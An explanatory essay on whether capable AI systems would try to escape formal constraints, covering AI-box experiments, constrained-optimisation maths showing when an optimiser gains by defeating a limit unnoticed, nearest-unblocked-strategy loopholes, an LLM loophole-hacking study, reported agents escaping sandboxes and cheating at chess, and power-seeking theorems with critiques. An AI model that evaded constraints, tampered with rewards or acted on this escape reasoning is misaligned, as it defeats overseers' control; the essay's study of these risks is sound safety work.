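# Formal constraints on AI systems, and whether a capable system would try to escape them

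## What is the argument that constraints are like a cage?

A formal constraint on an AI system is a precisely stated limit on what the system may do. Some constraints are written rules, such as an instruction never to delete a customer's files. Others are enforced by software, such as a blocked network connection, and a few come with a mathematical proof that a program will stay within some bound. Companies that build AI systems rely on these limits, and a central question in AI safety is whether they will still hold as the systems become more capable.

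Some critics think formal constraints on AI systems must eventually fail. They compare the constraints to a cage around a wild animal, which will look for a way out once it is strong and clever enough. This comparison combines two claims, that a capable system would try to escape and that it would get out. But a system might try and fail, like a prisoner in a secure prison, or get out without trying, like a sheep that wanders through a broken fence without noticing it.

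### Where a constraint can sit

Most current AI systems are neural networks, very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. A network's *policy* is the mapping from what it has received so far to what it does next. For a chatbot, the next action is a piece of text. For an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, it may be a command to a computer. An *objective* is a function that assigns scores to results, for example 1 if all tests passed and 0 otherwise. In *training*, software lets the network act, scores what it did using the objective, shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have scored better, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Large language models start with pre-training, in which the score measures how well the network predicts text that people wrote.

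Training a system to score highly doesn't necessarily make it aim for a high score. Training selects a policy that scored well in the situations it met, and researchers have to observe the policy in new situations to find out what it steers towards there. An *optimiser* in the strict sense searches for the actions that score highest on some objective. A chess engine comes close to this, but researchers disagree about how close a language model comes.

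Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program until it passes a set of tests, and does not want the agent to tamper with the tests. The company can put that constraint in three places. The first is the objective: training can deduct points whenever the network edits a test. A written instruction to leave the tests alone belongs here too, since it works only through what the network has learned to do with instructions. The second is between the system and its actions, where a gatekeeper program reads each command before it runs and refuses any that fails a specification, the exact statement of what counts as acceptable. The third is the agent's surroundings. The company can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and keep the master copy of the tests somewhere else.

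The first of these is a *rule* and the other two are *barriers*. Nothing outside the system enforces a rule, so it has no effect if the system's policy ignores it. A barrier works whatever the policy is, provided it was built properly. Containment is the use of barriers to keep a system's effects inside a chosen boundary. The claim that a smart enough AI will "get around its constraints" therefore depends on which kind of constraint is meant. A system that is disposed to get around a rule can do so, but getting around a barrier also requires a flaw in the barrier.

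### Tigers, obstacles and boxes

The best-known version of the comparison comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks helped found the current field. In an April 2025 television interview, reported by Nolan (2025) in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Hinton likened humanity to "somebody who has this really cute tiger cub" and said that we should worry unless we can be very sure it won't want to kill us when it grows up. He introduced this as the best way to understand the situation "emotionally", though many people who repeat the line claim more for it. NDTV was still using the comparison in September 2026, in the headline *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* (2026). By October Hinton was using another image, which Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, along with the news that he had joined 400 scientists in calling for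 a global body for AI containment.

Hinton came closer to the subject of cages at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 than he does with the tiger cub. Speaking about technology companies that hope to keep humans "dominant" over "submissive" machines, he said, "That's not going to work," according to Egan in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. He said the systems will be much smarter than us and will have "all sorts of ways to get around that". He also argued that smart systems will quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, which would give them a reason to use those ways. His own remedy was to build in something like a maternal instinct. He returned to the theme a year later, after AI agents from several companies had got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*,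 quotes him as doubting that people can keep control by "just outthinking them so they can't escape".

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, also compares AI to a young tiger, but to make a different point. On a podcast that the World Economic Forum recorded at Davos in January 2026, he explained that older AI systems followed rules written by programmers, whereas current ones learn from experience, which is "more like educating a young animal or a young child". You don't know whether the cub will turn out dangerous or friendly. The interviewer asked why developers could not simply write in something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which begin with a ban on harming humans. Bengio answered that companies already do this and that it doesn't work, because AI systems respond to instructions much as people do, and someone asked to behave well may still behave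 badly at times. Instructions also conflict with each other. An AI told to make a lot of money and to obey the law will meet cases where it can't do both, and it is not clear in advance which instruction it will follow.

This objection applies to rules, and Bengio does not extend it to barriers. In the short term, his research programme aims to build a gatekeeper that estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm, and vetoes the action if that probability exceeds a threshold people have set. Evidently, one can accept the comparison of AI to a caged tiger and still think barriers are worth building.

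An older version of the argument doesn't compare the AI to an animal. It appeared in March 2011 on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, in a thread titled *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* One contributor replied that an AI built as a utility-maximiser, a system that always picks whatever it expects to score highest, will treat any rule that limits its score as one of the "obstacles to be overcome". Another wrote that such rules "just become a problem to solve for the AI", but made an exception for a safeguard that was provably impossible to defeat. This version is a better starting point than the tiger because it specifies the kind of system it applies to and depends only on the machine's search for high-scoring options, not on fear or resentment.

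Confining an AI behind barriers is known as "boxing". The engineer Eric Drexler thought people could use superhuman machines safely by surrounding them with rules or physical confinement. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) replied in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He compared it to being locked in your house with a thin data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your time, he wrote, you would surely hit on "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. He also objected that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine weaker, and that people in competition would favour machines without them. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI in a text chat of at least two hours. His opponent played a guard, was sure that no argument could persuade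 him to open the box, and would collect $10, or $20 in the second game, if he held out. The rules barred real bribes, required the release to be voluntary, and forbade both sides from revealing what had passed between them. Yudkowsky won both games. He later played three more for higher stakes, won the first, lost the next two and stopped, as he recounts in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008). A few years later, Stuart Armstrong examined a confined system that only answers questions in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. He found that a good physical box would leave persuasion as the main way out, and that limiting answers to "yes", "no" or "undetermined" would slow persuasion considerably. He concluded that every design should include physical confinement, but that it would never be enough by itself.

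Three wins in five games, with secret transcripts and hand-picked opponents, is thin evidence, and Yudkowsky himself describes the results as "strictly anecdotal". A more basic problem is that boxing arguments address whether an escape would succeed but assume that the prisoner wants to leave. Vinge asks readers to imagine being locked up, and they bring a human wish for freedom to the exercise. Yudkowsky had money and pride at stake in getting out. Armstrong, the most careful of the three, adds "if it wanted to" when he describes what a boxed system could manage, but he does not examine whether it would want to.

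### Four premises

With the animal taken out, the claim that a capable system will escape its constraints needs four premises:

1. The constraint costs the system something it pursues.
2. The system can represent the constraint as part of the world, as a thing it could act on.
3. The system can find a gap in the constraint.
4. A gap exists.

A gap here is any course of action that leads to the result the designers wanted to prevent. It may break the constraint or go around it, and both count as circumvention.

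The premise about cost has a simple mathematical form. Let $U(\pi)$ be the score that a policy $\pi$ achieves on average, by the lights of whatever the system pursues. Let $\Pi$ be the set of all policies it could follow, and $\Pi_C$ the smaller set of policies that respect the constraint. The constraint costs the system something when

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} U(\pi) > \max_{\pi \in \Pi_C} U(\pi),$$

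that is, when the best result available without the constraint beats the best result available within it. Such a constraint is *binding*. For the agent that repairs programs, a ban on editing the tests costs next to nothing if an honest repair is within reach. If one of the tests contains a mistake, so that no correct program can pass it, the same ban stands between the agent and the whole of its score.

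Chess shows why the premise about representation is separate. The rules severely limit an ordinary chess engine, but its model of the world contains only a board and pieces, so it cannot try to change the rules. For a language model playing the same game with access to the computer, the position is a file that can be edited. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, mentions a study in which AI systems cheated at chess by overwriting the game's scripts.

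These two premises concern trying, which need not involve longing for anything. A system tries to escape a constraint if it selects certain actions because they lead past the constraint, and would select others if the constraint were gone. An experimenter can check this by removing the constraint and running the task again. A perfect optimiser will search for a gap if the constraint limits how well it can do on its objective and it can represent the constraint as the cause. A trained network in the same position could also search for a gap, but whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

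The other two premises concern whether an escape would succeed. Finding a gap depends on the system's skill, but whether a gap exists depends on how people built the constraint, and even a very intelligent system can't get through a constraint that has no gaps. Real constraints rarely meet that standard, because they include ordinary software, its configuration and often a person with the authority to let the system out. They are also more likely to fail the longer they have to hold. Hinton remarked of cyberattacks, in the same 2026 report by Egan, that the attacker needs to succeed only once and the defender every time. If each attempt had an independent chance of one in a thousand, a thousand attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success.

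When the constraint is a rule rather than a barrier, the two premises about succeeding are almost automatically true, because nothing outside the system stops it. A system that is disposed to break the rule and able to do the forbidden thing will do it, so the argument depends on whether the system would try. With a barrier, the argument needs all four premises. Greater capability makes a system more likely to represent its constraints and find the gaps in them. It can even make a slack constraint bind, since a more capable system has more uses for whatever the constraint rules out. But it does not determine what the system pursues, which is the subject of the first premise, so the phrase "once it is capable enough" supports the argument less than it seems to.

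A system can also get past its constraints without trying to. Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", told Egan that the agents in the 2026 incidents "didn't know they're cheating" and were only trying to complete their goals. If he is right, those agents were more like the sheep than the tiger, but they still entered other people's computers.

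### Where the comparison is weak

A tiger has its drives before anyone cages it. Evolution gave it hunger, territoriality and a dislike of confinement, and the cage frustrates all of them. An AI system has no such drives before training, which forms its dispositions. Developers often apply constraints during training by penalising forbidden actions, rewarding refusals and running the whole process inside a sandbox, so the constraints help shape what the system is disposed to do. In principle, training could produce a system that pursues nothing the constraints forbid. The premise that constraints frustrate a system's goals would then be false for that system, however capable it became.

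Hinton's own description of present systems does not fit the tiger comparison. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying that "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them", but nobody gives a tiger its goals. On this account, the danger comes from subgoals that a system derives from an assignment, so the danger depends on what the assignment is and how the system pursues it.

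Still, the difference is one of degree. Pre-training comes first, and Bengio suspects that a network trained to imitate people picks up human drives, including the wish not to die. If so, those drives are already present when later training in good conduct begins. A system also may not learn to respect a constraint that was present during training, since a policy that evades the constraint undetected can score just as well as one that obeys it. And some constraints are added only after training. When a customer installs a finished model and blocks its access to the network, the model's dispositions are already fixed, and its training may not have prepared it for that barrier.

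## Why would a constraint create pressure against itself?

Constrained optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best choice within a limit, makes precise the idea that a limit creates pressure to evade it. Suppose a program decides how much water a factory draws from a river each day. If the factory draws $x$ thousand litres, it scores $20x - x^2$ points. Each extra litre adds less to the score than the one before, and beyond 10 thousand litres, more water lowers the score. With no limit, the program chooses 10 thousand litres, and the factory scores 100 points.

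Now a permit caps the draw at 6. The score is still rising at that point, so the best permitted choice is 6, which scores 84. The cap is binding and lowers the program's best score by 16 points.

### What a limit costs

The slope of the score at $x$ is $20 - 2x$, which is 8 at the cap of 6, so permission to draw another ten litres a day would add about 0.08 points. Economists call this slope the *shadow price* of the constraint. It falls as the cap loosens, so a whole extra unit, from 6 to 7, adds 7 points rather than 8. The shadow price is 16 at a cap of 2 and 2 at a cap of 9. At a cap of 12 it is zero, because the program would stop at 10 anyway.

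A penalty equal to the shadow price could replace the cap. If the factory lost 8 points for every unit of water, its score would be $12x - x^2$, which is highest at 6, so the program would choose 6 without a cap. With a penalty of 4 points per unit, it would choose 8. This matters for AI because many constraints on learning systems are penalties in a training objective, and whoever sets the penalty has to guess the shadow price.

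The rate at which loosening a cap raises the score also changes when the system improves. Suppose better machinery raises the factory's score to $30x - x^2$. At the cap of 6, this rate rises from 8 to 18. With the fine of 8, the draw now rises to 11. Even at the cap of 12, which used to have no effect, the rate is now 6. In this sense, critics are right that constraints come under more strain as systems become more capable.

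### Limits in the definition and limits in the world

A shadow price does not by itself give a system a reason to raise the cap. A spreadsheet can solve the factory's problem if someone types in the score and asks for the best $x$ no greater than 6. It searches only values of $x$ within the cap. It can report the shadow price of 8, which may interest the factory's owner, but raising the cap is not one of its options, because the cap is part of the problem's definition.

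Things change if the program runs the pumps, and the cap is a valve that closes when the day's total reaches 6. The program's options are now commands to machines, and some of those commands might reach the valve's controller. Holding the valve open becomes one more plan to score. Let $p$ be the chance that the plan works, and let $F$ be the score if it fails. Success is worth 100 and leaving the valve alone is worth 84, so a program that maximises its expected score will try when

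$$p > \frac{84 - F}{100 - F}.$$

If a failed attempt scores 0, perhaps because inspectors shut the plant for the day, trying gives a higher expected score when the chance of success exceeds 0.84. A penalty of 100 for failure raises that threshold to 0.92 and a penalty of 1,000 raises it to about 0.985, but no finite penalty raises it to 1. A penalty works only if someone notices the attempt. If nobody does, and the program can fall back on its permitted 6, then $F$ is 84 and any chance of success makes trying worthwhile.

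The threshold depends just as much on what the program can score by complying. Suppose a drought cuts the permit to zero, so nothing within the cap scores above 0. Any chance of success then justifies an attempt if failure carries no penalty, and any chance above one half justifies it if the penalty is 100. An agent stuck on a task that it can't complete within its rules is in this position. Loosening the cap from 6 to 9 instead raises the best permitted score to 99 and the threshold to 0.99, which would take a penalty of 1,500 at the old cap. Where the designers can tolerate a generous limit, it is a surprisingly strong protection for the mechanism that enforces it.

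The same distinction appears in the 2011 forum thread *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* One contributor imagined a machine that maximises paperclips under a rule allowing it to create only 10,000 a day. It could delete the rule, build other machines without it, make giant paperclips that break into millions of small ones, or spin the Earth faster to shorten the day. Another contributor pointed out that the machine's incentive to do this depends on how its goal is written. A machine that is allowed to make ten paperclips a day but gets a point for every paperclip in existence would gain from making an eleventh. It would gain nothing if it instead got a point for each paperclip it made, up to ten points a day. The equivalent in the factory is a score that stays at 84 for any draw above 6. Opening the valve would then gain nothing, so any risk would make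 it a bad plan.

Capping the score doesn't fully solve the problem. A third participant observed that a machine trying to get as close as possible to its limit could spend unlimited resources checking how close it is, so the checking would need a limit too, and so on.

A capable system may also find a way to change a limit that its designers regard as part of the definition. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Russell (2019) discusses AlphaGo, the Go program that Google DeepMind trained by rewarding wins. He writes that such training works as long as the reward comes from "outside the universe", from a process that the system can never modify. He then imagines a far more capable successor, designed to maximise its reward signal, that works out from experiments that a computer and some people exist beyond the board. It learns to communicate with them through patterns of stones and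 persuades them to reprogram the signal so that it always indicates a win. The reward process was physically part of the world from the start, but only the more capable system could model it and reach it.

Russell's example is consistent with the point about capped scores, because his imagined program values the signal itself and so benefits from changing it. A program that judges every plan by a score with the cap built in gains nothing from removing the cap, even if it knows which file stores it. *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing*, an article in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, applies a similar distinction to internet access. A "limited" AI that suddenly received a connection would do nothing with it, because its programmers had not cleared it to think about the internet. "Opposition" means cutting the cable and shielding the room in the hope that an AI that wants internet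 access can't get it. The article recommends opposition only as a fallback.

### Going round a limit without breaking it

Suppose there is a well behind the factory, and the permit covers only the river. If water from either source earns the same points, the program can draw 6 from the river and 4 from the well and collect its 100 points. The valve works, and the factory fully complies with the permit. The plan involves no risky attempt, so none of the thresholds above apply. If the well taps the water that feeds the river, the river may lose the full 10 anyway.

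Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the general pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a system that ranks one plan best and, when that plan is penalised, may move to the most similar plan that doesn't trigger the penalty. Suppose the factory's owners notice that a draw of 10 kills fish, so they drop the cap and instead ban every draw between 9 and 11. The program moves to 9 or 11 and scores 99. If they widen the ban to everything between 8 and 12, it moves to 8 or 12 and scores 96. Plans close to the best one are usually almost as good, so a narrow ban lowers the optimiser's score only slightly and barely protects the fish.

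Arbital's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. Its programmers catch it planning to give people heroin and add a penalty for that. It then turns to cocaine, inventing a drug that isn't on the banned list, building a separate machine to administer the heroin, paying humans to administer it, and finally advertising. After each patch, the AI seems well behaved until it becomes capable enough to think of a new strategy. Eventually it finds that it could alter brains to produce their own opiates, and by then the programmers can no longer edit its goals.

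This explanation depends on three assumptions that Yudkowsky lists. The system must search for whatever leads to its goal, the range of options must be too rich for anyone to list all the close substitutes for a banned plan, and the designers must be unable to state exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, one can ban the centre square and check that no other square does the same job. A chess program has an exact definition of a win, so nobody needs to patch its criteria for good play. A ban can therefore be free of loopholes in a small, closed domain, but it becomes less reliable as the domain comes to resemble ordinary life.

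People behave this way too when money is at stake. *Can we rely on law*, a 2026 LessWrong post, gives a recent example. When American export controls limited how fast exported chips could exchange data, the chip company Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to get around the limit. The government tightened the rule in 2023, Nvidia responded with the H20, and a new licensing scheme followed in 2025.

Russell calls his version the loophole principle. Roughly, if a sufficiently capable machine has an incentive to bring something about, people will probably fail to stop it by writing prohibitions. He imagines a robot, Robbie, that serves only its owner, Harriet, who cares nothing for other people. When Harriet has two appointments at the same time, Robbie delays someone's plane. Making Harriet legally liable for what Robbie does gives Robbie a reason to avoid getting caught rather than a reason to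 behave. Even if the law could prevent the crimes, Robbie would still push into queues and find many other legal ways to benefit Harriet at other people's expense, and legislators would have to pass hundreds of laws a day to keep up. Russell suggests that humans leave most loopholes alone either because they understand the moral principles behind the law or because they lack the ingenuity to find them. Greater capability would make a machine better at finding loopholes without giving it an understanding of those principles.

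The usual comparison, which Russell also draws, is with tax law. A contributor to the 2011 thread described two businessmen in a country that takes half of everyone's earnings. One wants as much money as possible and routes his income through a legal foreign shelter. The other is glad to pay because it helps his country, so he never looks for a shelter. If no shelter existed, their tax returns would look the same. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares AI systems that exploit a badly specified reward to companies that employ teams of lawyers to avoid tax legally, and adds that a company might also try to influence the law itself. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers an AI with the goal of "maximum profit legally" and concludes that sanctions would surely fail to control it. The alternative is an AI that, like the second businessman, regards itself as bound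 by the law, but it is an open question whether anyone could build one or measure the difference.

The comparison with tax law supports the critics less than they tend to assume, since states do collect taxes. According to *Can we rely on law*, legal systems close common loopholes by amending the rules, and handle unusual ones with broad standards that a judge applies afterwards, such as the principle that substance matters more than form. A permit that banned "any arrangement that lowers the river" would cover the factory's well. But such a standard gives up the precision that makes a constraint formal, and it relies on a judge who can keep up with the cases. The post expresses optimism that law can cope with AI if institutions prepare, but much less if they don't. Rohin Shah, reviewing Russell's book for the *Alignment Newsletter*, objects that Russell's worry fits a world where one person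 suddenly has a superintelligent assistant. If everyone has one, the social penalties that restrain people now might scale up as well. Shah thinks the outcome depends on whether AI helps people more with violating norms or with detecting violations.

### When the score leaves something out

People thought of a permit because the factory's score contains no term for the river. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves what happens to quantities that a score omits. In its model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world and prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs among them. A robot receives a score that depends on only some of these attributes, and raises that score as far as it can.

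"Consequences of Misaligned AI" first proves that if the world settles down to a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's objective ends at its minimum. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and get a higher score, so it would not yet have reached the best state. The robot lowers the omitted attribute only because it can use those resources elsewhere.

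Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four quantities can't add up to more than 100. The best achievable result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the score counts only revenue and engagement, maximising it reduces the other two to zero and raises these two to about 7.1 each. The total drops to about 14, although the score rises from 10 to 14. In their simulations, the total rose at first and then fell, whichever pair of attributes the score included.

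The paper's main theorem gives the conditions under which the damage has no limit. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Then, for any level of human welfare, however low, a robot that fully optimises the incomplete score will bring welfare down to that level or below, whatever search method it uses. If omitted attributes can't fall very far, the loss is limited, and a state with all of them at their minimum "may not even be suboptimal", in the paper's words.

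The paper also contains a result in favour of constraints, although the result above is sometimes cited as proof that they are futile. If the robot has to hold every omitted attribute constant, and the score correctly reflects how much people value the rest, then every gain in its score makes people better off. A long list of specific bans can't guarantee this. But designers would have to enforce the broad constraint over a large set of attributes that they may not be able to name. The paper's other remedy is to keep revising the score. If the robot wastes nothing, and the score covers the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use, then small improvements in the score make people better off. Someone then has to update the score before the robot goes too far.

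### How well trained language models fit the mechanism

The argument that a constraint creates pressure against itself assumes a system that maximises an objective, takes its constraints into account when it plans, and could achieve more of its objective without them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell calls the first assumption the "standard model" of AI, in which people fix an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. He also expects a sufficiently capable machine of this kind to gather resources and resist interference, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Quantilisers, a proposed alternative, don't fit the model because they choose at random from among the better plans. It is far from obvious that trained networks fit it either.

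Russell himself calls it an oversimplification to say that AlphaGo has the purpose of winning. Near the end of a game, it picks a winning move if there is one, but when every move loses against perfect play, it picks more or less at random, without trying to set a trap. He concludes that reasoning from "suppose that robot R has purpose P" is useful for intuition but can't give theorems about real machines.

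Commenting on the Arbital article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that anyone would ever build a system to maximise a goal minus some improvised penalties, because the approach "looks totally doomed". Yudkowsky thought they really disagreed about whether advanced systems would maximise anything over a wide range of options, and he expected that they would. Practice partly supports each view. Developers do add penalties for particular kinds of misconduct, but training on a score need not produce a maximiser.

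The best evidence on language models comes from Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They took 32 real regulations with loopholes that legislators, courts or companies had later closed, removed the fixes, and turned each regulation into a simulated environment with a score. A language model read the regulation and the scoring rules and wrote plans. A second model worked out the consequences, and training rewarded the plans that scored well. Nobody told the first model to look for loopholes. Whenever a plan exploited one, the software added a rule against it, and later plans that broke the rule earned nothing. During training, the model found 61% of the historical loopholes. In an environment about airline tickets, a single plan matched nine of the ten fixes on the researchers' list. Under this plan, the traveller would book a cheap connecting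 flight, get off at the connection, carry only hand luggage so that no suitcase would travel on, and leave their frequent-flyer account off the booking.

The details look much like nearest unblocked strategies. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties by up to twenty, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them. When they ran five environments for 100 rounds instead of 10, scores levelled off early but the model kept finding new loopholes. Later plans often kept the mechanism of an earlier one and changed just enough to comply with the wording of the rule against it.

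It is less clear how much of this came from training on rewards. Without the extra training, the same model found 54% of the historical loopholes when the researchers sampled an equal number of plans from it. On invented regulations with planted loopholes, training directly on those regulations did no better than the best method without it. The historical loopholes came from news reports, forums and policy documents, the sort of text that language models learn from, so the model may have remembered some of them. But memory can't explain everything, because the trained model also found about half of the planted loopholes.

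The experiment also tests only part of the mechanism. The researchers built in the maximisation by giving extra reward in training to any plan that beat the previous best score. The constraints tended to bind because each new rule closed off a plan that had just succeeded. The rules were text that the model could read but not change, so it could go round them but not remove them. The study covered five open-weight models of modest size and did not test agents with access to real tools.

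Still, the result from plain sampling suggests that the maximiser can also be outside the network. A model with no tendency to maximise anything will produce some plans that get around a rule, simply because its plans vary. If a training process then selects plans by score alone, or a user asks for a hundred and keeps the most profitable, the plans that get around the rule are likely to survive whenever the rule is binding.

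## Would almost any goal give a system a reason to escape?

Whether a constraint binds depends on the system's goals, which developers can't yet reliably determine for a trained network. They could manage without knowing the goals if nearly every goal would give a system a reason to escape. The idea that this is so is called instrumental convergence.

An *instrumental goal* is something that a system pursues because it helps with another goal, as most people pursue money. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its usual form, which is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals because these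 would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. He listed five: survival, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. In Russell's example, a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee still has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off.

A sandbox keeps a system away from most of the world's computers, data and money, and lets its operators switch it off or retrain it. More computers could help a system that calculates digits of pi, and a laboratory could help one that searches for new medicines. If the thesis is right, confinement limits how well a system can achieve almost any goal.

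### One outcome inside, three outside

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this thesis. As a simple example of the argument, suppose a system can end up in one of four lasting outcomes, one inside its sandbox and three outside. It can leave without penalty and then pick whichever of the three its goal ranks highest. An observer who knows nothing about that goal might model the value of each outcome as an independent draw from the same distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so the best one lies outside the sandbox three times in four.

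The argument doesn't require independent draws. Any four different values, say 10, 7, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The 10 goes to the inside outcome in 6 of them and to an outside outcome in 18, so three times as many assignments favour leaving as favour staying. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean a count of this kind over the rearrangements of any given reward function.

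They also define the power of a position $s$, as an average over possible goals of how well an agent could do from there:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $R$ is the reward function and $V^*_R$ is the total reward that the best policy collects from $s$ onwards. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula leaves out the reward for the present position, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step. If each outcome's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the position inside the sandbox has a power of 1/2. The position just outside it has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

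The general theorem applies to agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. If one set of lasting outcomes contains a copy of another set plus at least one more outcome, most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set. Shutdown is usually a set of one, since nothing else can follow it. In Pac-Man, most ways of rewarding the game's states would lead an optimal player to avoid the ghosts, although most of them look nothing like the game's own scoring. The preference for more options also depends on foresight. In the paper's main example, with independent and identically distributed rewards, an agent with $\gamma = 0$ has no preference on average between a door that leads to more options and one that leads to fewer, because it considers only the state just behind each door.

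Leaving has an advantage only because the system can then choose among the three outcomes outside. If it landed in one of them at random, their average value would be as likely to fall below the value inside as above it, so leaving would be the better bet for only half of all goals.

### Training does not draw goals at random

Real developers don't choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements of a reward function may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good one. They also concede that even superhuman trained policies are rarely optimal, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over.

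The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, thinks these concessions yield most of what matters. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would favour one of the three harmful acts, but this doesn't make those acts likely, because upbringing doesn't shuffle values at random. He makes the same objection to an earlier theorem about resources by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. In their model, an agent strips a region of the universe of its resources whenever it can use them elsewhere and would gain more than it values in that region. Thorstad replies that the designers choose how much the agent values each region, and could make it place a very high value on the one where humans live.

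Even developers who shape a system's values carefully may leave the values that bear on escape to chance, or to whatever the network extrapolates from the rest. Training inside a sandbox gives the system a great deal of feedback about outcomes inside and very little about outcomes outside, which it hardly ever reaches. But the extrapolated values needn't resemble a random draw. A network that has learned to leave customers' files alone may well leave strangers' files alone too. Researchers would need experiments to find out how it extrapolates, since counting rearrangements can't show this.

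Richard Loosemore raised a related objection in 2014, which Thorstad discusses as the "wise fool problem". Loosemore objected that the usual stories involve a machine clever enough to outwit humanity, yet too stupid to grasp that its makers would hate what it is doing. A system that understood so much would also understand the reasons against its plan. The standard reply is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a system may know what its makers wanted and not care. Thorstad accepts that understanding and motivation are separate, but points out that anyone who predicts catastrophe has to argue for the missing motivation and can't just assume it.

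In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that language models don't take instructions as literally as the old thought experiments supposed. It is much weaker evidence about what an agent does four hours into a task that isn't going well, when the available shortcut is far less extreme, such as using someone else's password.

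Turner has also qualified his own work. In an early post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he softened his language because one of the relationships he had proved was "a bit tautological", with the same variable hidden on both sides. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains an example in which one action leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with 2/3, yet the first is the best choice for only a third of randomly drawn goals. This can happen because power is an average of how good the best results are, not a count of the goals that favor an action. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli also suggested that their results would extend to the internal goals of trained agents, but they introduced this as "some speculation".

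### Who counts the outcomes?

The figure of three in four depends on how finely we divide the world into outcomes. Suppose the system can count any of ten flocks of sheep while in the sandbox, and we treat each flock as a separate outcome. Ten of the thirteen outcomes then lie inside the sandbox, so by the same argument the system would have a reason to stay, rather than leave, in ten cases out of thirteen.

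Thorstad turns this into a dilemma for the theorem by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can wander through forever but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, most reward functions favour going there. Anyone who trusts the count must then accept that telling machines about Dreamland would be an easy solution to the whole problem. The alternative is to say that a clever machine would see through the trick because Dreamland's states are much alike, but that means admitting that the number of states was never what mattered.

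I don't think the second option is as damaging as it looks to the thesis itself, though it is damaging to the theorem.

Goals are usually about features of the world, such as how many proofs a system has finished or how much money a firm has made, and ten flocks of sheep hardly differ in those respects. The world outside a sandbox differs from the inside in many respects that a goal could be about. But this argument assumes something about what goals are like, so it no longer works for a system about which nobody knows anything.

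### Useful to have, worth going after

Bostrom infers that most agents will pursue whatever would help with most goals. Gallow rejects this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail. Similarly, if an AI's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, it would be irrational for it to hoard resources or develop new technology on the way, because that would delay the milk.

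Gallow then accepts, for the sake of argument, that goals are random. In a one-off choice between two actions, a random goal is equally likely to favour either. With more options, or a series of choices, he finds three biases: towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards actions that allow more choices later. The biases can be modest. In one example, the probabilities of choosing three actions that leave different amounts to chance are 38%, 33% and 29%.

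Like the three-in-four result, the bias towards later choices arises because the best of several draws tends to beat a single draw. But it isn't a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. All else being equal, a random goal favours Russian roulette, because more plans include it.

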